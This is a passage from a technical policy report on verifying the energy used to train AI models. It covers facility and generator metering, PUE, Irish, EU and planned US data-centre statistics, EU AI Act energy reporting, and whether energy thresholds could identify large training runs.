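| Olmo 3 (2026) | GPU readings | Factor of 1.74 | 1.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Assumed power per module | Processor in the module only | Left out |

The Apertus report gives about 1.1 GWh for the logged training runs, which took 2 million GPU-hours, and about 5 GWh for the 9 million GPU-hours allocated to the whole project. The smaller figure leaves out later training stages, testing and experiments, and neither figure includes time when reserved machines sat idle. The report lists what each figure covers, but a reader who saw only one of them could misjudge the energy use by a factor of about 4.5.

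Outsiders who know only a run's GPU-hours still have to guess the power. *Position* does this for DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. It assumes that the chips averaged 50% of their 700-watt rating because the model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, which gives about 1 GWh before cooling. But using fewer parameters doesn't necessarily lower the chips' power, because they can process more text in the same hour. At the 974 watts per GPU from the Brookhaven server, the run would have used 2.7 GWh.

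These disclosures also come from fairly small projects. The largest single training effort among them, the original Apertus model, used roughly 5 GWh, less than 2% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. All of the disclosures start from GPU-hours in the developer's own logs, multiplied by either the chip's built-in power reading or an assumed power. None includes a comparison with a meter on the building.

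## What a facility meter records that a hardware count does not

Nearly every large data centre has a meter on its grid connection, because the utility needs one for billing. The developer doesn't own this meter, and its readings include electricity that chip sensors miss, such as the power for cooling. But it gives only a single total for everything behind it, and it doesn't record power that the site generates for itself.

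### From the grid connection to the chip

Large sites usually take electricity from the grid at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage in steps, and switchgear divides the supply among the buildings. In each building, one branch runs the chillers, pumps and fans. Another feeds the computers through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries carry the load for a few minutes if the grid fails, until backup generators start. Power distribution units then pass the electricity to the racks, and a power supply inside each server converts it to the low voltages that chips need. Every step loses some energy as heat.

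A meter can sit at any of these points. The owners and reading intervals below are typical, but they vary from site to site.

| Metering point | What the reading includes | Usual owner | Usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Everything the site takes from the grid, including cooling and losses | Utility or network company | 15 to 60 minutes, with a monthly bill |
| On-site generators | Electricity they produce | Site or power-plant owner | Minutes to an hour |
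| Feeder to one building | That building's computers and usually its cooling | Site operator | Seconds to minutes |
| UPS output | IT equipment and the losses in the wiring that feeds it | Site operator | Seconds to minutes |
| Rack | The equipment in one rack | Site operator or tenant | Seconds to minutes |
| Server or chip sensor | One server or one chip | Whoever runs the server | Fractions of a second to a minute |

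Meters closer to the chips give more detail about particular machines, but the developer or its landlord is more likely to control them. A utility's meter for a large customer is normally accurate to within about 0.5%, and the utility loses money if the meter reads low. Rack and server readings are much better for isolating a training run, but an inspector has to trust the operator's instruments or test them. One test is to compare the sum of the internal readings with the total energy entering the site. If the operator had understated the readings from one hall, the sum would be lower than expected.

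Accurate readings from different points can differ a good deal. In the earlier example, 12,500 H100 servers train at 80% utilization in a facility with a PUE of 1.145. Suppose that on-site gas turbines supply 250 GWh of the facility's electricity, and that the wiring between the UPS and the servers loses 2%.

| Metering point | Reading for the year |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | 579 GWh |
| On-site turbines | 250 GWh |
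| UPS output | 739 GWh |
| Server power supplies | 724 GWh |

The site used 829 GWh, the sum of the first two readings. A developer could report its electricity use as 579, 724, 739 or 829 GWh and support any of these figures with meter readings. A reporting rule therefore has to specify the metering point as well as the unit.

PUE also depends on where the IT load is metered. Dividing the 829 GWh by the reading at the servers gives 1.145, but dividing it by the reading at the UPS gives 1.12. An operator that moved its IT meter from the servers to the UPS would report a better PUE without saving any electricity.

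Batteries distort the timing of metered energy use much more than the total. The example site has an average load of about 95 MW, so a 100 MWh battery could run it for roughly an hour. Over a 100-day training run, any difference between the battery's charge at the start and at the end would hardly affect the total. But a large battery can smooth out rapid changes in the metered load that might otherwise help an outsider recognise the type of work.

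### Power generated on the site

To find a site's total energy use, a checker has to account for every route by which electricity enters or leaves:

$$E_{\text{facility}} = E_{\text{import}} + E_{\text{generated}} - E_{\text{export}} - \Delta E_{\text{stored}}$$

$E_{\text{import}}$ is the energy drawn from the grid, $E_{\text{export}}$ is the energy sent to it, $E_{\text{generated}}$ is the output of generators on the site, and $\Delta E_{\text{stored}}$ is any increase in the energy held in batteries. The utility's meter covers only imports and exports.

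If a site runs mainly on its own turbines, as Grok 4's apparently did, a grid meter misses most of the energy it uses. If turbines had supplied 70% of the estimated 310 GWh used to train Grok 4, the grid meter would have recorded only 93 GWh. A checker who treated that as the total and used the correct energy per operation would have estimated 1.5 × 10^26 operations instead of 5 × 10^26.

The obvious solution is a meter on the generators. Where there isn't one, fuel deliveries give a rougher figure. Gas turbines might turn 30% to 40% of the energy in their fuel into electricity, depending on their design, so 900 GWh of gas would produce 270 to 360 GWh of electricity. Knowing the turbine model and how hard it ran would narrow the range. A gas supplier's invoices also have some of the independence of a utility bill, since the supplier has its own reasons to measure what it delivers. If another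 company owns the turbines and sells the power to the data centre, that company's invoices would show directly how much electricity it supplied.

### What the meter adds to a count

If a developer used about 830 GWh, reported 400 GWh and said that its 12,500 servers had mostly been waiting for requests, a count of the servers could not disprove the report, because estimating energy from a count requires assuming a utilization. Meters on both the grid connection and the turbines would show the higher figure, because they record the energy that the servers and the cooling used.

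The developer could then accept the total and say that only 400 GWh of it went to training, which the meter readings cannot disprove. But the readings limit how much energy the developer can leave out altogether, so to file a false report, the developer has to misstate what the energy was used for.

Combining a meter reading with a server count gives an estimate of utilization, which LBNL had to take from conversations with experts. In the example, 829 GWh spread over 12,500 servers, at a PUE of 1.145, comes to 6.6 kW per server. At the operating and idle power used earlier, this corresponds to 80% utilization. But the estimate is sensitive to operating power and PUE. It would rise to 90% if operating power were 70% of the server's rating instead of 76%, and fall to 66% if the PUE were 1.3. Metering the IT equipment separately would remove the uncertainty about PUE, but an inspector would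 still need power readings from a sample of working servers.

A meter can also expose hardware that the inspector didn't see. Servers in a locked room are missing from the count, but they draw power through the same connection. If the example site had used 1,100 GWh, above the 970 GWh maximum for the servers counted, the inspector would know there were more machines or one of the assumptions was badly wrong. Hidden servers are harder to detect when the declared ones are partly idle. If the meter read 829 GWh, the hidden servers' energy would look like higher utilization of the declared ones.

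### What the meter leaves out

In a colocation data centre, where a landlord rents space to many companies, a single utility meter on the grid connection may record their combined energy use. Landlords often meter individual racks or rooms to bill their tenants, and those readings can separate one company's use from another's, but not two jobs that a single company runs on the same servers. To separate those, an inspector needs the operator's own logs of which job ran where and when.

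Frequent readings help if the dates of the training run are known. Suppose a run lasts 72 days, from 10 March to 20 May. Monthly bills would cover the 92 days from March to May, and if the load were steady, they would include 28% more energy than the site used during the run. Hourly readings would let the inspector count only the energy used between those dates. They would also show whether the load rose and fell when the developer said the run started and ended.

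A facility meter doesn't show which model of chip used the electricity. Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI used 2.2 picojoules per operation to train Grok 4 on H100s. At that rate, 829 GWh would be enough for about 1.4 × 10^27 operations. Chips two years newer might perform almost twice as many with the same energy. An inspector can read the model off the hardware during a count, which is the clearest advantage of counting over metering. Neither method shows which number format the chips used, although the format also affects energy per operation.

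Both methods can miss part of a training run that is spread over several sites. Google's 2023 technical report on its Gemini models describes training the largest one across multiple data centres. If a developer divided a 310 GWh run equally among three sites, each would use about 103 GWh for it. An inspector who knew about only one site could read its meter correctly, count every server there and still miss two-thirds of the run. The check therefore has to begin with a complete list of sites, which the developer usually supplies.

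### Why connection capacity is not consumption

The most commonly available figure for an American site is the size of its grid connection in megawatts, which is the most power the site is allowed to draw. Its average draw is usually far lower, and LBNL assumes it is about 50% of that limit.

The example site shows how a gap of that size can arise. Its 12,500 servers have a combined rating of 127.5 MW. The designers have to provide for the highest load, including cooling on the hottest days. If they use Epoch AI's peak ratio of 1.4, the facility needs 179 MW, and a modest margin brings that to 200 MW. But the servers never reach their combined rating, and the cooling rarely works at its maximum.

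| How the servers run | Average load of the site | Share of a 200 MW connection | Energy in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without a break | 111 MW | 55% | 972 GWh |
| Training, 80% utilization | 95 MW | 47% | 829 GWh |
| Inference, 20% utilization | 46 MW | 23% | 399 GWh |
| Using the whole connection | 200 MW | 100% | 1,752 GWh |

The training site is close to LBNL's average, but this only weakly supports the 50%, because the average covers many kinds of sites. Some companies also request power for buildings they have not yet filled, which lowers the share, and other sites could run their equipment closer to the limit than the training site does. The national average could easily be wrong by a factor of two for a single site. For the inference site in the table, it would give 876 GWh instead of 399 GWh.

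Capacity is more useful as an upper limit. A site with a 200 MW connection and no generators of its own cannot use more than 480 GWh in 100 days, whatever its hardware. If a developer reported a 600 GWh run there in that time, either the report would be wrong or the site would have another source of power. But the limit is too loose to catch most underreporting.

Most estimates from satellite images and permits are also estimates of capacity. Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat, so the number and size of the cooling units outside a building indicate how much power it can take. Permits for gas turbines and backup generators give their maximum output. Both sources are poor evidence of how many gigawatt-hours a site went on to use. Images taken over several months can also show when a building received its cooling equipment, which helps establish the earliest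 date a large run could have started there. Satellite images and permits may be most useful to a checker for finding sites that a developer left off its list.

### What Irish meters show

Ireland is unusual in publishing a national total for data-centre electricity use based on meter readings. Its Central Statistics Office gives figures to the end of 2025 in *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2025* (2026).

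| Year | Data centres | Share of all metered electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 GWh | 5% |
| 2018 | 2,182 GWh | 8% |
| 2021 | 4,012 GWh | 14% |
| 2023 | 6,339 GWh | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 GWh | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 GWh | 23% |

Ireland's data centres used more electricity in 2025 than its urban households, which accounted for 18% of national use. Growth in data-centre use slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in both 2024 and 2025, while other customers' use grew by 2% in 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, data centres used 1,991 GWh, an average load of about 900 MW, which is less than the power capacity of the computing hardware at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site.

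Even these totals depend on some judgement. The electricity records the CSO uses do not mark which customers are data centres, so its statisticians search for the names of known operators, consult industry reports and the internet, and check what business customers with very high use are in. This should work well for large, separate buildings. It is less likely to pick up a server room in a bank or a hospital, because the meter there covers the whole building and the customer is not a data-centre company.

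A hardware model is supposed to include such rooms, so a comparison for Ireland would have to adjust for them. But LBNL's model covers only the United States, and the 2020 recount estimated world regions, so neither gives an Irish total to compare with the 2,182 GWh metered in 2018.

Comparing growth rates is a poor substitute. Irish use nearly tripled from 2018 to 2023, while LBNL's estimates for the United States somewhat more than doubled. Both show rapid growth after 2018, which mildly supports LBNL's model. But Irish growth also depends on how many companies chose to build in Ireland instead of elsewhere. Irish data centres increased their use by 76% from 2015 to 2018, which is consistent with the recount's estimate that the world's use rose by only 6% from 2010 to 2018.

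The Irish total is also too broad to reveal a training run. A run of 310 GWh would be 4% of what the country's data centres used in 2025, and less than half of that year's increase. Someone who knew only the national figure could not tell whether a developer had trained a large model in Ireland or several companies had opened ordinary data centres.

### Reports from operators in the European Union

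The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW to report their total energy use and the energy use of their IT equipment, along with details such as water use and reused heat. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May.

The threshold is low by the standards of AI training. About 50 of the H100 servers in the example, with some 400 GPUs, would reach it. The scheme leaves out smaller server rooms and data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, so its total should be lower than that of a model that includes them.

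Figures for both total and IT energy are more useful than a utility bill because they give a PUE for each site. The quality of that PUE depends on whether operators have IT meters and where they put them. At colocation sites, the landlord knows how much electricity each tenant used but may know little about the tenant's servers.

In Ireland, a meter reading exists whether or not the data centre cooperates with the statisticians. The EU scheme depends on operators filing, and officials have to estimate the missing figures when one doesn't. The scheme's public database gives only aggregated figures, so an outside researcher cannot use it to check one developer's site.

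### The planned American survey

The United States has no metered national total to compare with LBNL's model. In 2026, the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) began testing ways to collect one. On 25 March, EIA (2026) announced three pilot studies and said it had identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It planned to ask each company about at least one site, using online forms in the two states and interviews in the third area.

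In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren two weeks later, EIA (2026) said that answering the pilot surveys was voluntary and that the answers would not become official statistics. The topics included annual electricity use, PUE, servers, cooling and on-site generation, but each company would answer only some of the questions. EIA expected to finish these pilots and a second set in at least three more states by the end of September. It then planned to develop a mandatory survey.

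The proposal, published on 27 November in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, describes a new annual survey, Form EIA-872, for every data centre with an IT design capacity of 1 MW or more. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA expects 1,400 respondents, each taking just under nine hours to complete the form. The first survey would take place in 2027 and cover 2026. Comments are open until 26 January 2027, and the form still needs federal approval.

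Voltgrid News points out that, despite EIA's earlier plan, the notice does not specify whether companies would have to answer. It also does not list the questions. The definition of a data centre is fairly clear. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes it as a separate building or a clearly marked area for IT equipment, together with the systems that power and cool it. The definition also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. An annual total for a whole campus would be useful for national statistics but would make it hard to isolate a training run that used one building for three months.

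Congress has since approved a second source of data. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*. 商傳媒 reports that the law requires EIA to expand Form 861, the annual report that electric utilities file, to cover computing loads. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, which says that utilities would have to report electricity sold to data centres separately.

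That requirement applies to utilities, so it doesn't determine whether data-centre operators must complete Form EIA-872. But it should produce a total that doesn't depend on operators' cooperation, much like the Irish one. Utilities will first have to identify which customers are data centres. Their sales figures will also exclude power that a site generates itself, which the operators' survey could include if EIA keeps the pilots' question about it. If both cover a site, a large difference between its reported use and the utility's sales to it would suggest on-site generation or an error.

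Neither source is likely to help a regulator check one developer directly. EIA would publish the survey results only in aggregate, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act. That law allows identifiable answers to be used only for statistical purposes, so EIA could not pass a company's form to an enforcement agency without the company's consent. A regulator that wanted a particular site's meter readings would need its own power to demand them, under AI or energy-use rules.

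The survey could be more useful for resolving the dispute between hardware models. If EIA keeps to its schedule, the first round will cover 2026, for which LBNL's growth rates imply about 300 TWh and the IEA's imply about 240 TWh. A reliable total would show which forecast was closer for that year and allow the first comparison of LBNL's model with a national figure collected from the sites themselves.

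That comparison will depend heavily on whether the survey is mandatory. Twenty campuses with an average load of 250 MW each would use about 44 TWh a year, nearly three-quarters of the gap between the two forecasts. If their owners declined to answer, EIA would have to estimate their use, perhaps from the same kind of hardware data that LBNL relies on. The 1 MW threshold would also exclude many small server rooms that LBNL counts, so a survey result of 270 TWh would not by itself show that LBNL's total was too high.

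A close match could also hide errors that cancel out, such as overcounting chips and underestimating their utilization. Site-level answers about PUE and servers, like those in the pilots, would help researchers find these errors.

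## Energy reporting duties and energy thresholds for AI training

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must tell a regulator, if asked, how much energy they used to train a model. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks and include those behind chatbots. But a provider can calculate the energy figure from its own hardware records without reading a meter.

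### What the AI Act requires

*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to include in a model's technical documentation the computational resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations, and the training time. The provider must also include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If the consumption is unknown, the provider may base the figure on "information about computational resources used".

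A provider can therefore multiply its GPU-hours by the chip's rated power and report the result instead of a meter reading. For the run of 10^26 operations on H100s in the earlier example, that gives 49 GWh, or 56 GWh with PUE, compared with about 78 GWh using measured server power. All three figures seem to satisfy the Annex, which specifies neither a system boundary nor a metering point.

The rule also makes reported energy less useful for checking reported computation. Suppose a provider used 2 × 10^26 operations, declares 10^26, and calculates its energy use from the declared number. Both figures will be half their true values, so they will agree with each other. Calculating energy from computation may be common. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, expects providers to track training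 computation anyway for purposes such as "deriving energy consumption".

The Annex doesn't specify which activities "energy consumption of the model" includes. For example, it is unclear whether it includes fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model for particular tasks. For the small language model Bloomz-7B, *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) cites 51,686 kWh for training and another 7,571 kWh for fine-tuning, an increase of 15%.

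### How providers fill in the form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that providers can sign to help show that they comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* has a field for the "measured or estimated" energy used for training. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets more detail than national authorities on training computation and training time, but both get the same energy figure.

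| Item | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Energy used for training | MWh, at least two significant figures | The same |

Neither the AI Office nor national authorities receive the form automatically. The AI Office has to request particular items, state its legal basis and purpose, and keep the answers confidential. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Companies that build products on the model don't see the training figures, and neither does the public unless the provider publishes them. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years, so the AI Office could ask how a provider's energy figure had changed. Open-source models are exempt unless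 they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for risks from the most capable models.

A provider may enter "N/A" for energy if a cloud or hardware company has withheld information needed for an estimate, but the provider must then say what is missing. This should be rare, because a provider that knows its GPU-hours can nearly always make a rough estimate using the hardware's specification sheet.

Dividing the energy entered on the form by the chip-days gives a simple test of consistency. For the example run, a provider would enter 1.0 × 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^6 H100 days and 78,000 MWh. These entries give about 1.1 kW per GPU, or anywhere from 0.93 to 1.3 kW if the provider rounded the chip-days to one significant figure, as the form permits. An energy entry of 56,000 MWh would give 0.67 to 0.93 kW, which would suggest that the provider had left out much of the server's energy use. But if a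 provider left a month of training out of all three entries, the test would not detect the omission. The form also has no field for PUE, the number format or the location of the data centre, although a provider could mention them in its description of its method, which has a recommended length of 100 words.

### No official method for measuring energy

Article 53.5 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to adopt detailed rules for measuring and calculating computation and energy, with the aim of "comparable and verifiable documentation". The Commission appears not to have used this power. Under the form's instructions, providers describe their own method when no such rules exist.

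The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main amendment to the AI Act so far, took effect in July. It postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but did not alter Annex XI or the articles on general-purpose models that refer to it, and it kept the Commission's power to set a method. It also gave the AI Office powers to enter business premises and copy records, but only to supervise certain AI systems, not the documentation of the underlying models. These powers cover only premises in the Union, so the Office could not use them to enter a training site in Ohio.

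In April 2026 the Commission opened a consultation for a study of AI energy use, with responses due by 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The study could lead to a measurement framework and perhaps an energy label for AI models, as Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports. The label may not go ahead, because the Commission lacks a legal basis for it under the Act, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*.

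Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that standards bodies have not yet delivered the energy standards that the Commission requested, so there are no detailed documentation requirements. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) note in *VERA* that COMPL-AI, a tool for testing models against the Act, collects training energy through a form that the user fills in. Their own software measures energy directly, but only the energy used to evaluate a finished model.

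The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A provider could therefore face a fine for reporting no energy figure, but it would be much harder for the Commission to show that a figure of 56 GWh was wrong.

### The stricter rules for computation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are far more precise about computation. Under their annex, providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, if they document their assumptions. Energy has no equivalent margin. The 56 GWh estimate would not meet a 30% margin, because 78 GWh is 39% higher.

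The guidelines describe two methods. One starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

One method estimates the number of operations in a training run from the hardware, as $C = N \times L \times H \times U$, where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ the chip's peak speed and $U$ its average utilization. The other method uses the model instead. For many large language models, $C$ is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text that the model trains on.

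In the hardware method, $U$ is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, but the guidelines call it only "GPU utilisation". Monitoring software often uses that name for the share of time a chip is busy, which was 93% in the Brookhaven test. A provider that entered 93% for $U$ when its chips reached 40% of peak speed would overstate its computation by a factor of 2.3.

The 30% margin matters most near a threshold. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the Act's threshold of 10^25.

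The guidelines also set out which work counts. Providers must include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, including samples that they later discard. They can leave out:

- synthetic data that anyone can access
- evaluations and safety tests
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- the training of separate models that only help with training, such as reward models
- calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

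All of these use electricity, so a meter reading and a correct count under the guidelines can cover different work. Repeated calculations are one example. Training consists of forward passes, in which the model makes predictions, and backward passes, which calculate how to improve the model and take about twice as many operations. Chips can save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them later. Doing this for the whole model adds a third to the operations but nothing to the official count. Kimpson and colleagues count every operation the hardware performs because a power meter registers the electricity used by all of them.

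Synthetic data can make an even larger difference. For Olmo 3, generating the data took about as much energy as the final training runs. Under the guidelines, a developer would have to count that computation if it kept the data private but could exclude it if it published the data.

### Thresholds in different units

Most thresholds for AI training are set in total operations. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The 2023 US executive order required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Such a cluster, running at 40% of its peak, would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

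| Unit of the limit | Example | Outside evidence | What weakens a fixed limit over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 10^25 in the EU, formerly 10^26 in the US | None that shows the number directly | Better training methods |
| Computing capacity | 10^20 operations per second in the 2023 US order | A count of the chips | Better training methods, longer runs |
| Site power | 500 kW for EU data-centre reports | Grid connection, cooling equipment | More efficient chips, better training methods, longer runs |
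| Energy | One possible indicator in the AI Act | Grid and generator meters | More efficient chips, better training methods |

A power limit does not account for how long a run lasts. A run that uses 78 GWh in 90 days draws an average of 36 MW, but one that uses the same energy over a year draws only 9 MW. A limit of 20 MW would therefore cover only the faster run, even if both produced the same model.

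Power thresholds, such as the EU's 500 kW and the 1 MW planned for the American survey, determine which data centres must supply statistics and are unrelated to what a model can do. In *Information Is Power*, a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maksimov calls on Congress to require operators to report each data centre's energy use, with separate figures for IT equipment, cooling and power delivery, and for training and inference. Maksimov's main reasons are grid reliability and better forecasts. Separate figures for training and inference would also interest an AI regulator, but they would have to come from operators' own records.

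Energy has a small role in the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk, though the rules set no energy threshold. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations. The criteria in *Annex XIII* include the amount of computation, which the Commission can measure in operations or infer from a combination of other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration and energy consumption of training.

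### What one energy limit would permit

Suppose a regulator wanted to cover training runs above 10^26 operations and set an energy limit of 78 GWh for the whole facility, based on the H100 example. The number of operations that a developer could perform within the limit is:

$$N_{\max} = \frac{E_{\text{limit}} \times 0.4 \times H}{P \times \text{PUE}}$$

$H$ is the GPU's peak speed, 0.4 is the share of that peak it achieves, and $P$ is the average power per GPU, including its share of the rest of the server's power. The table applies the formula to eight-GPU servers with three generations of Nvidia chips: the A100 from 2020, the H100 from 2022 and the B200 from 2024. Nvidia rates the servers at 6.5, 10.2 and 14.3 kW respectively. The calculation assumes a PUE of 1.145 and that each server averages 76% of its rated power, as the H100 server did in tests.

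| Chip and number format | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Operations within 78 GWh | Energy for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 157 GWh |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 78 GWh |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 39 GWh |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 48 GWh |
| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 24 GWh |
| B200, 4-bit | 9,000 | 6.5 × 10^26 | 12 GWh |

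The same 78 GWh permits 13 times as many operations in the last row as in the first. The figures for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic are probably too high, because developers usually keep some steps in a more precise format, which reduces the speedup. If 8-bit training made an H100 only 1.4 times as fast, the limit would permit 1.4 × 10^26 operations instead of 2.0 × 10^26. But even in 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 can do more than three times as many operations as the A100 with the same energy.

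The regulator could lower the limit as chips improve. If efficiency rises by 40% a year, the limit would have to fall by 29% a year to keep pace, from 78 GWh to about 15 GWh after five years. Developers still using old chips would then reach the limit with much less computation than the regulator had intended.

More efficient chips let developers perform more operations within the same energy limit. A limit on the number of operations, such as 10^26, avoids this problem because it allows the same amount of computation on any chip. The guidelines also count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so changing the number format doesn't reduce the count. Better training methods weaken both kinds of limit, because they let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations.

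### How the boundary decides which runs are covered

The 78 GWh limit applies to the whole facility. If the law referred only to "the energy used for training", developers could reasonably choose other boundaries. The table assumes the H100 and 16-bit arithmetic throughout and varies only what the limit covers.

| What the limit covers | Power per GPU | Operations within 78 GWh | Energy of a run with 1.2 × 10^26 operations |
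|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | 600 W | 1.9 × 10^26 | 51 GWh |
| Whole servers | 974 W | 1.1 × 10^26 | 82 GWh |
| Facility with a PUE of 1.145 | 1,115 W | 1.0 × 10^26 | 94 GWh |
| Facility with a PUE of 1.45 | 1,412 W | 0.8 × 10^26 | 119 GWh |

The run in the last column is well below the limit if only the GPUs' energy counts, and above it in every other case. A developer could therefore avoid the rules by truthfully reporting only the readings from its GPUs' sensors.

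Specifying the whole facility would settle that question, but whether the law covered a run would then depend on the building's cooling. A run of 9 × 10^25 operations would use 70 GWh in a building with a PUE of 1.145 and 89 GWh in one with a PUE of 1.45. The law would cover only the second, even though both developers had done the same work on identical servers. A limit on server energy would be fairer, but it would require meters inside the building. The operator usually owns those meters, so the limit would lose some of the independence that makes energy an attractive measure.

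### Is an energy threshold worth having?

The main argument for an energy threshold is that heavy electricity use is hard to hide. An average load of 36 MW equals the use of about 30,000 American households, and the cooling equipment it requires is visible in satellite images. The utility already meters the electricity it sells, and a regulator with the right powers could obtain the readings without seeing the developer's code or logs.

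The energy is already metered, but outsiders can't necessarily see the readings. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of thirteen large operators of AI data centres. It found that only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the company. An energy threshold would therefore still need a law compelling disclosure.

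Opponents can point to the drift in the first table and to the limit's effect on developers with less efficient equipment. A developer with A100s would reach 78 GWh after half as much computation as a competitor with H100s. Poor software has the same effect. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s would use 104 GWh at 30% of peak speed and 62 GWh at 50%, so a 78 GWh limit would cover only the slower run. If the aim is to identify the most capable models, the limit targets the wrong developers, because those best able to build such models also tend to have the newest chips and the best engineers.

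Counting wasted electricity would be less of an objection in an environmental law, where the waste is part of the problem. The AI Act has both environmental and safety aims, and its energy reporting serves the environmental ones reasonably well. Using the same figure to sort models by risk would have different accuracy requirements.

Supporters can reply that an energy threshold need not trigger duties automatically. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds in much the same way, as a first filter that picks out models for closer study. The AI Act's threshold also allows a second look, since a provider can contest the classification. Under such an energy rule, the regulator could respond to a high reading by asking for the chip model, number format and training logs, and would impose duties only on the basis of what it found.

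This reply is persuasive on fairness because a developer with old chips would face some questions instead of full safety duties. It deals with drift only if the regulator sets the trigger low enough to catch runs on the most efficient hardware. To catch every run of 10^26 operations in the first table, the trigger could be no higher than 12 GWh. A run on A100s would reach a 12 GWh trigger at about 8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the target.

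A low trigger would also catch many sites that do no training. A data centre with an average load of 1.4 MW uses 12 GWh in a year. Applying the trigger to a shorter period would exclude the smaller sites, since using 12 GWh in 90 days takes an average load of 5.6 MW, but many ordinary data centres draw that much too. The regulator would need a quick way to rule them out, such as a declaration of how many AI chips each site has, backed by occasional inspections.

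The trigger would also have to use metered energy. If developers could calculate their energy use from their computing records, as Annex XI permits, a developer that understated its computation could also stay below the trigger.

Whether the approach is practical depends on the size of the runs the regulator wants to find. A run of 10^27 operations would use at least 120 GWh on any hardware in the table, or an average of 56 MW for 90 days, which relatively few sites can supply. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the same calculation gives a trigger of 1.2 GWh. A load of about 0.6 MW would use that in 90 days, and a company could run it in part of an ordinary data centre without noticeably changing the site's electricity bill.

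## Experiments on inferring computation from power readings

The total energy used at a site might help an outsider estimate how much computation ran there, and moment-to-moment changes in power might help show what kind of work it was. Researchers studied both questions in 2026, mostly on single chips and in simulations.

### Why one energy total fits many amounts of computation

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy an Nvidia A100 used per operation when multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which makes up most of the arithmetic in training. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, so they knew how many operations the chip performed. Across 60 variants of the multiplication, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules.

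| What they varied | Largest effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit to 32-bit | 13.5-fold |
| The values in the matrices | 1.9-fold |
| Where in memory the data came from | 1.04-fold |
| Clock speed and voltage | Not measured, estimated at 1.5-fold |

The values being multiplied matter because circuits use energy when bits switch between 0 and 1, so multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying varied numbers. Memory had a small effect because this kind of multiplication reuses each number many times. The effect would probably be larger for work that spends more time fetching data.

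One kilowatt-hour used by the chip could therefore power between 1.8 × 10^17 and 4.6 × 10^18 operations. The ends of that range are unrealistic for training, since the variant that used the least energy per operation multiplied only zeros. But even within one 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, a factor of two.

Other chips show similar effects. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test in which an A100 drew 67% more power with random values than with constant ones. It also cites a study of four GPU models, including the H100, in which changing the values changed power draw by nearly 40%. Measurements in *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) imply that Intel's Gaudi 2 chip uses about 1.0 picojoule per operation for small matrices and 0.56 for larger ones in the same 8-bit format.

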